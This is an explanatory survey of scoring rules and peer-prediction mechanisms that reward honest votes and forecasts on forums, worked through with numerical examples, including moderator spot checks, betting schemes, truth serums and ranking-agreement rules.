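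If the curve has a straight stretch, several reports earn the same expected score. A site that only marks upvotes and downvotes right or wrong uses a V-shaped curve. That rule is proper, but a user who is 51 percent sure of approval casts the same vote as one who is 99 percent sure.

### A second-price payment as a scoring rule

The quadratic rule is also a form of second-price rule. Suppose a site sells a ticket that pays 1 point if the moderator approves the post. The user reports r, and the site draws a price at random between 0 and 1. If the price is below r, the user buys the ticket at that price. Averaged over possible prices, the user gains r − r²/2 after approval and loses r²/2 after rejection.

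The first amount equals 1/2 − (1 − r)²/2. The user therefore faces half the quadratic penalty, plus a bonus of 1/2 after approval, whatever the report. A false report lowers the user's average payoff by (r − p)²/2, which is also what a bidder loses on average by misstating a value in a second-price auction against a uniformly distributed rival bid.

Drawing the price from a different distribution gives a different proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Mark Schervish that matches nearly every proper rule for yes/no forecasts to some weighting of the prices. Equal weights give the quadratic rule, and putting all the weight on a price of 1/2 gives the right-or-wrong rule. A site that features posts with at least a 90 percent chance of approval could draw most of its prices near 0.9 to penalize errors there more heavily. The logarithmic rule requires infinite total weight, so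 no lottery over prices can reproduce it.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) extends the idea to any decision. If a site makes the best decision for a user given the belief they report, and the user bears the consequences, they can't gain by misreporting it.

### Checking a small share of posts

Moderators can't judge every post. If they check a random 1 percent, the expected penalty for each report falls to a hundredth of what it would be if they checked them all. Honest reporting is still best for a user who cares only about the score, but the penalty is now too weak to outweigh other motives.

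Suppose a user wants a friend's post to do well and gains k points for each unit by which their report rises. If the site checks a share q of posts and multiplies the squared error by s, the user's best report is their honest estimate p plus k/(2qs), capped at 1. With k = 0.1 and s = 1, the user overstates by 0.05 if the site checks every post. If it checks 1 percent, the formula gives an overstatement of 5, so the user reports 1. Setting s to 100 brings the overstatement back to 0.05.

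The stakes must also be large enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study students who grade one another's work while teaching assistants check some of the grades. Unchecked grades earn a fixed reward. Careful, honest grading is a dominant strategy if the chance of a check, multiplied by the extra reward a careful grader expects when checked, is at least as large as the value the student places on the effort saved by not grading carefully. If a student values the effort of reading an essay at 1 point, and reading it raises the expected reward for a checked grade by 10 points, the assistants must check at least 10 percent of grades. If they check only 1 percent, the difference must be at least 100 points. Gao and colleagues also prove that, for all the peer-prediction rules they examined,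 scoring the unchecked grades against other students' grades wouldn't reduce the number of checks required.

Scaling up the penalties makes individual scores much noisier. For the user who honestly reports 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 and the standard deviation is about 0.1 when moderators check every post. When they check 1 percent of posts and multiply penalties by 100, this user usually receives no penalty and occasionally receives one of 16 or 36. The average is still 0.24, but the standard deviation is 2.6.

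An exaggerator who reports 1 on the same posts has a lower penalty than this user 60 percent of the time after one checked post. After ten checked posts, which takes about 1,000 ratings, the exaggerator is ahead only 5 percent of the time and tied another 12 percent. A site should therefore be slow to promote or demote users based on their scores. Prizes for the highest scorers are also risky, because someone who wants to finish first can gain from extreme reports. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) mentions one forecasting project that gave perks to its top 2 percent.

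A site can cut the noise by adding a fixed credit for every checked post. A credit of 24 points turns penalties of 16 and 36 into a gain of 8 and a loss of 12. The standard deviation falls to about 1, and the best report doesn't change.

The checks must also be random. Suppose moderators notice bad posts more easily, so a post they would reject is three times as likely to get a verdict as one they would approve. If the user thinks a post has a 0.6 chance of approval, its chance given that it gets a verdict is 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.4), or one third, so the user's best report is one third instead of 0.6. A site can still check some posts more often than others if it knows each post's chance of selection and divides the penalty by that chance.

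Posts that moderators have already judged in private can replace new checks. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) uses known-answer questions this way, mixing them at random with the rest. Workers tick every answer they think possible. They get only the minimum payment if they miss the correct answer to any known-answer question, and otherwise their bonus shrinks by a fixed percentage for each wrong tick. If the reduction is 10 percent, a worker who has ticked every answer they think possible gains by removing a tick only if that answer has less than a 10 percent chance of being correct.

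### Buterin's bets on a moderator's decisions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed using occasional checks to filter out spam and scams before moderators can get to them. Users vote by betting Ethereum's currency, ether, at even odds on what a moderator would decide. If users bet a total of 40 ether on approval and 30 on rejection, the system matches 30 against 30, so each user who bet on approval risks only 0.75 ether for every 1 they bet. Software hides or flags posts with more ether bet against them than for them.

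A day or two later, the moderator judges a few posts, perhaps fewer than one in 10,000. The system picks them at random or in proportion to the amount bet. It settles the bets on those posts and returns the money bet on all other posts.

Even odds give users a reason to bet on the side they think is more likely to win. A user who thinks approval has a 60 percent chance expects to gain 0.2 for each unit matched on that side, whatever the totals are. But the size of a bet depends on wealth as well as confidence, so the totals don't give a probability. That matters less for obvious spam, because nearly everyone who looks at it is almost certain.

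The more serious weakness is the small expected winnings. Buterin suggested making authors bet about 50 cents on their own posts, so that anyone who flagged spam would have something to win. If the moderator checks one post in 10,000, that prize is worth 0.005 cents on average. Software might collect it across thousands of posts, but few people would bother. The site can't multiply the losses by 10,000 to compensate, because bettors can't lose more than they put down.

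An upvote that nobody opposes also risks nothing. Buterin defended the scheme by arguing that scammers who upvote their own posts create winnings for anyone who bets against them. He also warned that a single moderator could bet on their own decisions, and preferred to have a group decide by open vote. He intended the scheme only for unambiguous cases, because on matters of taste a site should ask for the community's own opinion rather than its prediction of a moderator's opinion.

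### The LessWrong proposal

*Improving on the Karma System*, a 2021 proposal on LessWrong, would apply similar bets to judgements of quality. Users rate posts from 0.5 to 5 stars, and each rating's weight depends on the user's record as a judge. Moderators review a sample of posts, favouring controversial ones, and publish their own ratings. The site then settles an even-odds bet with each user who rated the post earlier.

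To set the bet, the site fits two bell curves, one to the earlier ratings and one to those ratings plus the user's. The curves are supposed to cross between their averages, and the user bets that the moderator's rating will fall on the user's side of the crossing. If a share P of the second curve lies on that side, the user stakes a fraction 2P − 1 of their reputation, with a minimum of 1 point.

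In the proposal's example, a post starts with two artificial ratings that average 2.75, and a user with 3 points of reputation rates it 4. The average rises to 3.5, and the curves from before and after the vote cross at about 3. Roughly 71.5 percent of the second curve lies above the crossing, so the user stakes 1.29 points on the moderator giving more than 3 stars.

These bets were meant to make users give posts the ratings they expected a moderator to give, but this had not been proved. Working out the same example for higher ratings shows that the bets do not have this effect.

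| User's rating | User wins if the moderator gives more than | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.29 |
| 4.5 | 3.32 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.56 | 1.00 |

A rating of 5 spreads the ratings out more, which widens the second curve and lowers the stake. A rating of 4 wins whenever a rating of 5 would, and wins more. A user who is certain that the moderator will give 5 stars should therefore rate the post 4. This incentive to underrate exists whatever shape moderators' ratings follow, although the author had suspected that users might gain from strategic ratings if moderators' ratings didn't follow a bell curve.

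More moderate ratings cause a different failure. If the same user rates the post 2, 2.5, 3 or 3.5, the second curve is higher than the first at both averages. The curves don't cross between those averages, so the rules don't define a bet.

New users also risk nothing, because the site gives anyone with no reputation the 1 point required for a bet. A random guess at even odds leaves them with either 2 points or none, an average gain of 1 point.

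A simpler penalty would solve the first two problems. The site could charge users the squared difference between their rating and the moderator's. A user who thinks the moderator is equally likely to give 3 or 5 stars then does best by reporting 4, the expected rating.

### Turning scores into voting weight

Users may care more about their influence than their score, and influence depends on everyone's scores. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) shows that if users want only a high weight in absolute terms, a rule for updating weights keeps them honest exactly when it is a proper scoring rule. Freeman and colleagues object that doubling everyone's weight would give nobody more influence. They show that a proper scoring rule can fail to keep users honest when they want a larger share of the total weight.

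Suppose three raters have equal weights, and the site multiplies each weight by 1 minus half the squared error. Two raters report a probability of 0 that the moderator will approve a post, and the third thinks the probability is 0.5. If the moderator approves the post, the other two each lose half their weight, so the third's remaining weight becomes a larger share of the total. The third rater therefore maximizes their expected share by reporting about 0.53 instead of 0.5. This raises the expected share only from 38.55 to 38.57 percent, but a site can remove the gain altogether.

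Freeman and colleagues do this by comparing each rater's penalty with the weighted average:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own penalty − average penalty)),

where η sets the speed of the updates. With η at one half, three equal raters with penalties of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.40 end up with shares of 36, 34 and 30 percent. The shares always add up to 100 percent, and each rater's share falls in a straight line as their own penalty rises. Minimizing the expected penalty therefore maximizes the expected share.

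The method also limits the site's total penalty. If the site tunes η to the number of verdicts and follows raters in proportion to their shares, its total penalty exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 2√(T ln K) on average, for K raters and T verdicts. With 100 raters and 10,000 verdicts, this bound is about 0.04 per verdict. The honesty guarantee covers only raters who look one update ahead. Freeman and colleagues offer another method that keeps raters honest when they plan further ahead, but the evidence that it becomes accurate comes only from simulations.

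### Forecasting the moderator

A scored user has to predict the moderator's mistakes too. If a specialist finds an error in a proof that the moderator will probably miss, the specialist can expect the best score by reporting a high chance of approval. Specialists who mark the proof down anyway lose weight to raters who tend to miss the same errors as the moderator. Drawing the moderator at random from a varied panel would weaken this effect. *Improving Karma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests another target, ranking posts by forecasts of how they will do in the forum's next review. Raters would then have to predict the taste of a larger group.

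Forecasts can also change the verdict. Suppose a moderator sees a trusted user's report r before deciding, and approves with probability 0.5 + 0.2r. A report of 0.625 would be accurate, because it leads to a 62.5 percent chance of approval. But under the quadratic rule, the user scores slightly better on average by reporting 0.667, because pushing the moderator towards approval makes the verdict easier to predict. Hiding the forecasts until the moderator has decided prevents this.

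Even a perfect forecast of approval doesn't measure how much readers want a post. A short correction that matters to almost nobody and a guide that hundreds of people would use could both have a 90 percent chance of approval.

### Joining forecasts with payments for preferences

A site can collect a valuation and a forecast from the same person. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes an auction in which merchants bid for an advertising slot and state the probability that a customer will buy their coupon. The same auction could sell a featured slot on a forum. Suppose the site counts a probability p of reader approval as worth p² to readers. One author values the slot at 0.3 and forecasts approval at 0.8, for a total of 0.3 + 0.8² = 0.94. The best rival's total is 0.75.

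The first author wins and pays 0.75 minus a proper score for the forecast. The author receives 0.21 if readers approve and pays 1.39 if they don't, for an average payment of 0.11. The expected gain is 0.3 − 0.11 = 0.19, which is the gap between the two totals, as in a second-price auction.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) addresses the harder case in which a whole group both forecasts and votes. Suppose a forum's members must choose which of two guides to pin. Guide A is worth 40 points to members and 10 to newcomers, and Guide B is worth 30 to each group, so B has the higher total. Newcomers don't vote, but a later survey will measure how much the pinned guide helped them.

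Members first forecast how much each guide would help newcomers, and the site averages the forecasts. Members then buy votes at a quadratic price, as in the lottery that Eguia and colleagues studied. The site adds simulated voters to represent the newcomers, with valuations that match the forecasts. The lottery picks a guide. After the survey, the site scores each member's forecast for that guide by its squared error and compares the result with the group's average score.

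Members might vote for a guide because they expect their forecasts about it to score well. To prevent this, the site divides each forecasting score by the chance the chosen guide had in the lottery. If Guide A had a 20 percent chance, its scores are multiplied by five, so voting can't change a forecast's expected score. The correction works only because the lottery gives every option some chance.

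Members might also lie in their forecasts to help the guide they prefer. They can gain at most what the decision is worth to them, and the site sets the forecasting stakes high enough that they would lose more than that by telling a large lie. Small lies can still benefit them, and they also vote strategically, so the mechanism limits the damage but doesn't make anyone completely honest.

For two options, let T be the total value of the better one divided by the largest value that any single member places on either. Monroe and Waggoner prove that in equilibrium the group keeps at least

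1 − 2√ε/T − (4/T)^(2/5)

of the best possible value, where a smaller ε means heavier forecasting penalties. With ε = 1, the guarantee is 11 percent when T is 10, 70 percent when it is 100 and 89 percent when it is 1,000. It therefore says little about a small committee.

The proof assumes that members know one another's valuations and that honest forecasts average out to the right answer. The site also needs a rough limit on how large any one valuation can be, and must work out how the simulated voters should vote. The proof requires members' information to concern only the effect on outsiders, so it doesn't cover readers who would change their own valuation of a guide after learning that it was wrong. Dividing by an option's chance in the lottery also makes scores erratic, because if an option with a 1 percent chance wins, every forecaster's gain or loss is multiplied by 100.

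## Scoring votes against other people's votes

Even if no moderator ever judges a post, a site can score readers by comparing their votes, because one reader's opinion of a post is evidence of another's. The simplest such rule, *output agreement*, gives a voter a point for matching the vote of another voter picked at random. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish. Two players saw the same picture, typed labels for it and scored if their labels matched. The game banned some words and paired players at random for each picture, which made it hard for partners to collude.

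Players in such a game have no reason to share what only they know. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other player will. Typing "lynx" gives a better chance of a match, so the player leaves out "Iberian" and guesses what most people would say.

The same thing can happen on a forum. Suppose 80 percent of posts are good, and each reader independently judges a post correctly 90 percent of the time. If a reader dislikes a post, there is a 65 percent chance that another reader dislikes it too, so an honest downvote is more likely to match the other reader's vote. But if 95 percent of posts are good, a reader who dislikes one has probably misjudged it, and there is a 64 percent chance that another reader likes it. Upvoting is then more likely to match, so readers who are rewarded for matching have a reason to hide their criticism. With readers this accurate,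 this happens whenever more than 90 percent of posts are good.

Even when honesty is an equilibrium, another equilibrium can give voters higher scores. On the forum where 80 percent of posts are good, two honest readers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. If everyone upvotes everything, they match every time, and a reader who casts an honest downvote loses a point. Upvoting everything is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which voters ignore what they know.

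Lehmann also describes rules that score each report against the average of many others instead of a single peer's report. Under these rules, people have more reason to be honest if they think the average is closer to the truth than their own opinion, but the method's inventors acknowledge that it is not fully incentive-compatible.

### Scoring the forecast behind a vote

*Peer prediction* removes the reason to guess the majority. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a version in which a reader only has to vote. The site uses that vote to forecast how likely another reader is to upvote, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule once the other reader has voted.

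Take the forum where 95 percent of posts are good. A reader who likes a post should expect another reader to like it with probability 0.895, and a reader who dislikes it should expect this with probability 0.643. The site therefore treats an upvote as a forecast of 0.895 and a downvote as a forecast of 0.643. Under the quadratic rule, a reader who dislikes the post faces these average penalties:

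| Vote | Forecast that the site scores | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Down (honest) | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Up | 0.895 | 0.293 |

The honest downvote has the higher expected score, even though the other reader will probably upvote, because it corresponds to the more accurate forecast. The same argument works with any strictly proper scoring rule, as long as different opinions lead to different forecasts. But it assumes that the other reader votes honestly, so it shows only that honest voting is an equilibrium.

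The gain from honesty can be small. In Miller and colleagues' example using the logarithmic rule, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one about −0.75. As with scores based on a moderator's verdict, the site can multiply all the scores to strengthen the incentive and add a constant to offset losses.

Forum votes usually arrive one at a time, and later voters can see earlier votes. The site can account for this by updating its forecasts after every vote and scoring each vote against the next. But the last voter has no reason to be honest, because no later vote exists to score theirs against. That makes the last vote a poor check on the one before it, and the same problem then affects each earlier vote, back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest hiding the last three votes until all three are in, then scoring each against another of the three.

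The main practical difficulty is that the site has to know how common good posts are and how often readers judge them correctly. It can estimate both from past votes, but readers with their own reasons to disagree with the estimates may gain by misreporting. The site also has to model groups with different tastes separately, for example when fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies rate the same films.

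Peer prediction also still has the uninformative equilibrium. On the same forum, honest readers receive an average penalty of 0.113. If everyone upvotes everything, the penalty falls to 0.011, while a lone downvote carries a penalty of 0.128. Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018) note in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* that rules that use only the votes on a single item have uninformative equilibria with higher payoffs than honesty. The later rules therefore require more information from voters or compare votes across several posts.

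### Asking voters to predict the result

The *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each voter for a vote and a prediction of how everyone else will vote. The site doesn't have to know what voters believed beforehand, although they must all have started with the same beliefs. A voter who gives answer k scores

ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ x_m ln(p_m / x_m),

where x_k is the share of voters who gave answer k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_m is the voter's own prediction for answer m. The sum covers all the possible answers, and α sets the weight on predictions.

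The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 percent of voters downvote a post, but the average prediction was 15 percent. Each downvoter scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, while each upvoter scores about ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The second term scores the voter's prediction with the logarithmic rule.

Voting honestly is worthwhile because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. On the forum where 80 percent of posts are good, a reader who dislikes a post expects 65 percent of other readers to dislike it, while a reader who likes it expects only 12 percent to dislike it. Readers who dislike the post therefore think the average prediction of how many people dislike it will be too low, so a downvote will score well.

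If everyone upvotes and correctly predicts that everyone else will, they all score 0. Honest voters average more than 0 if α is below 1. According to Kamble and colleagues, no other equilibrium gives voters a higher average score than the honest one. The guarantee of honesty requires a large number of voters, but many posts get only a few votes.

In 2012 Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version for two answers that works with as few as three voters. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all vote on a post and predict the chance that another reader will upvote it. To score Ana, the site takes Ben's prediction, p_B, and moves it up by δ if she upvotes or down by δ if she downvotes. It then scores the result as a forecast of Cal's vote and adds a score for her own prediction, p_A:

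S(p_B ± δ, v_C) + S(p_A, v_C), with S(p, v) = 2pv − p².

Here v_C is 1 if Cal upvotes and 0 if he doesn't. This S is the quadratic rule, written as a reward.

Suppose Ben likes the post and predicts 0.88. If Ana knew this and also liked the post, she would estimate a 0.90 chance that Cal upvotes it. If she disliked it, she would estimate 0.74. The two shifted forecasts are equally far from 0.88, so the one on the same side of 0.88 as Ana's estimate is closer to that estimate and has the higher expected score. Ana doesn't have to know Ben's prediction, because voting honestly is the better choice whatever he predicts.

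Witkowski and Parkes set δ to the smaller of p_B and 1 − p_B so that the forecast stays between 0 and 1. But the version for small groups lacks an advantage of Prelec's rule, because if everyone upvotes and predicts that everyone else will, they all get the highest possible score of 2.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by habit

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a scoring rule under which upvoting everything earns nothing on average, without asking readers for predictions. A reader gains a point if their vote on a post matches another reader's vote on it, and loses a point if it matches that reader's vote on a different post. The subtraction cancels the agreement that habit alone would produce.

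On the forum where 80 percent of posts are good, honest readers upvote 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the time. Votes on different posts therefore match with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. Votes on the same post match with probability 0.82, so the average score is 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205.

| How people vote | Match on the same post (output agreement score) | Match on different posts | Dasgupta–Ghosh score |
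|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Everyone upvotes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One reader upvotes everything, the rest are honest | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Everyone votes the opposite of what they think | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |

The last row is less of a problem than it looks, because reversing everyone's votes would preserve the information in them, and people would soon notice that the site's worst posts were at the top.

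The subtraction fails if all voters respond to the same irrelevant feature of a post. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives the example of graders who judge an essay by its first word. Suppose half the posts on the forum have titles beginning with A to L, and everyone upvotes exactly those. Their votes always match on the same post and match half the time on different posts, so they average 0.5, more than twice the honest score. Frongillo and colleagues think it is impossible to rule out such behaviour completely.

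Giving more points for matches on rare answers also discourages habitual upvoting. The *peer truth serum* divides the reward for a match by the answer's frequency. If 74 percent of votes are upvotes, a reader gets 1/0.74 = 1.35 points for matching another reader's upvote and 1/0.26 = 3.85 for matching a downvote. Honest readers average 1.53 points, but someone who always votes the same way while the others are honest averages 1.

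Kamble and colleagues instead base the reward on how often two people agree on each answer across all the items. Each person can rate as few as one item if there are many items overall. With enough items, honesty is an equilibrium, and any advantage another symmetric equilibrium has over it shrinks towards zero. Their proof treats each person's answer as a random draw from the same population, which suits a question about whether a repairman arrived on time better than one about whether a film was enjoyable.

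### More answers and more posts

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof covers only questions with two possible answers. In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the rule to any number of answers, in a version called *correlated agreement*. The site works out which pairs of answers occur on the same post more often than by chance. If 4 stars and 5 stars are such a pair, the site counts one reader's 4 and another's 5 as a match. It then subtracts matches on different posts as before.

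Yuqing Kong's *determinant rule*, published in 2020, doesn't require the site to know which answers go together. When the two possible answers are an upvote and a downvote, the rule takes four posts that both readers have voted on and splits them into two pairs. A pair scores 0 unless each reader has upvoted one post and downvoted the other. It scores 1 if they upvoted the same post and −1 if they upvoted different ones. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores.

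Let a be the chance that both readers upvote a post, d the chance that both downvote it, and b and c the chances of the two kinds of disagreement. The average payment is then

4(ad − bc)².

ad − bc is the determinant of the two-by-two table of votes, and it is zero if the readers' votes are unrelated. A reader who mixes lies or random votes into their reports multiplies this determinant by a number between −1 and 1, so its square can't rise. This holds even if the other reader is dishonest, as long as both readers treat every post the same way.

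However, the payments are very noisy. On the example forum, a = 0.65, d = 0.17 and b = c = 0.09, so honest readers average only 0.042 points for each set of four posts. They get zero points for about 94 percent of these sets.

Two papers from 2026 show that a designer can't do much better with fewer posts. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) study rules for votes with two possible answers. Under these rules, honesty is best however the readers' opinions are related, and unrelated votes earn zero on average. With three posts or fewer, the only such rule always pays zero on average. With four or five, the average payment must be a multiple of the determinant rule's. Other average payments are possible only with six or more. Dasgupta and Ghosh need fewer posts because they assume that readers' opinions are positively related.

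Aznag and colleagues also derive the least noisy version of the determinant rule for any fixed number of posts, and describe another rule that uses a varying number of posts, averaging fewer than three.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to longer scales. With n possible answers, a rule with these properties needs at least 2n posts, so two readers who rate posts from 1 to 5 stars must have rated at least ten of the same posts. If one reader gives stars and the other only votes up or down, no fixed number of posts is enough, and the reader who gives stars must earn zero on average. So a site that lets people choose between scales would have to convert their ratings to a common scale before scoring them.

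These limits apply only if the rule has to discourage every way of distorting one's opinions. Kong shows that four posts are enough for a scale of any length if readers can only swap labels, vote without regard to the post, or mix the two.

### When a vote hides a finer opinion

Every rule so far assumes that a reader's opinion is as simple as the vote, but readers usually have a more detailed opinion and have to decide how good a post must be to deserve an upvote. Miller and colleagues raised this problem in their original work and showed how to get honest answers on a coarse scale when items are either good or bad, but they left more complicated cases open. Frongillo and colleagues show that the problem undermines most of the later rules too.

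In the main example, a reader's opinion of a post is a number equal to the post's quality plus the reader's own error. Quality and error both follow a standard bell curve centered at 0. The site announces a threshold, and readers are supposed to upvote a post if their opinion of it is above the threshold.

Suppose the site uses output agreement and announces a threshold of 0.1. If readers knew only which side of the threshold their opinion was on, honest voting would be an equilibrium, because a reader above the threshold would expect another reader to agree with probability 0.64, and a reader below it would expect agreement with probability 0.69.

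But a reader whose opinion is 0.11, just above the threshold of 0.1, expects another reader's opinion to be about half as high, at 0.055, because half of the variation in opinions is error. The chance that the other reader is above 0.1 and upvotes is just over 0.48, so a downvote is slightly more likely to match.

Once readers near 0.11 start downvoting, the effective threshold rises, and readers just above the new threshold face the same choice. If everyone else uses threshold t, a reader's best threshold is 2t, because a reader at 2t expects another reader to be at t. Frongillo and colleagues have only a few readers adjust at a time, so the threshold drifts slowly. The table shows what would happen if everyone adjusted fully in each round.

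| Round | Threshold under output agreement | Posts upvoted | Threshold under Dasgupta–Ghosh | Posts upvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 47% | 0.1 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 44% | 0.027 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 39% | 0.007 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 29% | 0.002 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1% | 0.0001 | 50% |

Under output agreement, readers end up downvoting everything. If the site had announced a threshold of −0.1, they would have ended up upvoting everything. A threshold of exactly 0 is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because the smallest error starts a drift toward one of these extremes. So in this example, output agreement produces no useful votes in the long run, although it works according to the standard analysis.

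The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule does much better. The reader at 0.11 still thinks another reader will upvote with a probability of just over 0.48, but only 47 percent of all votes are upvotes. This reader therefore expects an upvote to match more often than the overall upvote rate would predict. The threshold moves towards 0 and stays there, so votes remain informative.

However, the site no longer controls what an upvote means. Even if it wants readers to upvote only the best tenth of posts, they will gradually lower their standards until they upvote half. Witkowski and Parkes's rule and the determinant rule lead to the same threshold in this example.

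More stable thresholds are possible when opinions form clusters. If opinions fall into two well-separated clusters, as they might with obvious spam and ordinary posts, even output agreement has a stable threshold between them. With three such clusters, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule has two stable thresholds, and the site can choose between them. But a site can't control how its readers' opinions are distributed and often won't know the distribution.

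### Asking for more levels than the site will show

Frongillo and colleagues fix this by asking readers for a more detailed rating and converting it to an upvote or downvote afterwards. Readers rate each post from 1 to 4, and the site scores the ratings with correlated agreement, counting neighbouring levels as a match. In the same example, readers settle on thresholds of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The site can then count only 4s as upvotes, or 3s and 4s, or everything except 1s, which upvotes roughly the top 30, 50 or 70 percent of posts, respectively.

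The scale needs at least four levels for this. With three, the middle level would match every other level, so readers would earn nothing by choosing it and would stop using it. The site could use three levels and count only identical ratings as matches, but the outer thresholds would then fall to 0 unless readers were fairly accurate. In the example, the variance of their errors would have to be at most two thirds of the variance in quality.

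The site can still choose thresholds only from the points where readers settle, which depend on the distribution of opinions. More levels give it more points to choose from. Frongillo and colleagues found these thresholds numerically for bell-shaped distributions of opinion, so a forum with a different distribution would have to find its own thresholds.

### Readers who want a badge

Readers may care more about reaching a threshold, such as the score required for a badge, than about their average score. They may then do better by voting dishonestly, even under a rule that gives honest readers the highest average. Under the peer truth serum, for example, matching downvotes earn the top score of 3.85. An honest reader has a 17 percent chance of getting that score on any one post, while someone who downvotes everything has a 26 percent chance. If a badge requires the top score, downvoting everything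 gives a reader a better chance of earning it, despite the lower average score.

In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for scoring rules under which, when everyone else is honest, an honest reader is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever score the badge requires. They find that no existing rule does this without strong assumptions about how opinions are related.

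A simple solution is for the site to convert each score into a probability between 0 and 1 and award a fixed prize with that probability. Readers either win the prize or don't, so they want only the best chance of winning, and voting honestly gives them that chance. Miller and colleagues had suggested the same method for readers who dislike risk.

The lottery makes scores much noisier. On the example forum, a single Dasgupta–Ghosh score averages 0.205 on a scale from −1 to 1. An honest reader therefore wins about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a reader who upvotes everything. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by splitting the posts into batches, running a lottery for each batch and averaging the results.

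They also propose a less noisy rule for up-or-down votes, called *enforced agreement*. The site decides in advance how many upvotes it will count from each reader. Suppose it counts five upvotes in every ten posts, and a reader upvotes eight. The site changes three of them to downvotes at random, then scores the reader by simple agreement with another reader. Casting extra upvotes no longer helps, because some of them will replace honest ones. The rule requires only that readers' opinions are positively related.

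In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, fixing the number at half the posts usually separated careful readers from careless ones better than the other rules with the same guarantee. With more than two possible answers, enforced agreement loses that guarantee, and splitting the peer truth serum into batches worked best.

### Scoring whole rankings

A ranking avoids the threshold problem because a reader only has to say which posts are better than others. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, score readers on how well their rankings match. For every pair of posts, a reader gains a point if another reader puts the two in the same order and loses a point if not. With M posts, the score against one other reader is

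M(M − 1)/2 − 2d,

where d is the number of pairs on which the two disagree, known as the Kendall tau distance. If Ana ranks four posts A, B, C, D and Ben ranks them B, A, C, D, they disagree on one pair out of six. Each of them scores 6 − 2 = 4.

This applies output agreement to pairs, but it doesn't encourage people to guess the majority in the same way. Even if most posts are good, either post in a pair is equally likely to be the better one before anybody reads them. A reader who prefers A to B therefore has reason to think that others probably do too, however small the difference. Chen and colleagues prove that ranking honestly is best for anyone who wants a higher score, including someone trying to earn a badge.

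The proof requires that nobody expects one post to be better than another before reading them. This fails on a forum if a famous author wrote one of the posts. A reader who thinks the famous author's post is slightly worse may still expect most people to prefer it, and so gain by ranking it higher. The proof also requires each reader to be more likely to order two posts correctly than incorrectly, but readers can differ in accuracy.

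The same guarantee holds if readers rank only a few posts each, or name their top three out of ten. When readers rank different sets of posts, the site should compare each reader with one other reader, picked at random, instead of adding up comparisons with everyone. Adding up the scores can leave an honest reader more likely to get the lowest total if some of the other readers are much less accurate.

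An uninformative equilibrium remains, because everyone could rank the posts alphabetically and agree on every pair. Chen and colleagues suggest giving each reader the posts under random labels, so readers have no common order to copy. Under a further technical condition, no strategy that ignores the labels then scores higher on average than honesty, and only reversing every ranking scores as high. On a forum, readers could still sort the posts by title even if the list were shuffled, because titles can't easily be hidden.

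Chen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated rankings and on a dataset of people's preferences for types of sushi. Its scores tracked the quality of readers' reports better than those of the other rules they tried. The tests assumed particular strategies, so they don't show whether people given the rule would be honest. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules and found little evidence for any of them on whether people would be honest.

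### Paying voters for being on the winning side

Blockchain governance raises a similar problem, but with money at stake and one decision at a time. Owners of ada, the Cardano network's currency, can delegate their voting power to representatives, who vote on changes to the network. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, ask how to pay these representatives to study proposals and vote for what they think is right.

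In the model, each proposal is either good or bad. A representative who makes effort x, between 0 and 1/2, judges it correctly with probability 1/2 + x. More effort attracts more delegated votes. Representatives care only about their pay and the cost of their effort.

The simplest rule divides a fixed budget among representatives in proportion to their voting power, however they vote. This gives them a reason to make an effort, but no reason to vote one way or the other. Beccuti and Schneider's alternative pays only those on the winning side, again in proportion to voting power, and only if that side includes more than half the representatives. If all representatives make the same effort, each earns strictly more by voting for the option they think is more likely to be right than by voting against it.

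That kind of honesty isn't always informative. Suppose 80 percent of proposals are good and representatives judge them correctly 70 percent of the time. A representative who judges a proposal bad should still think there is a 63 percent chance it is good. An honest representative therefore votes to accept every proposal, whatever they judged it to be.

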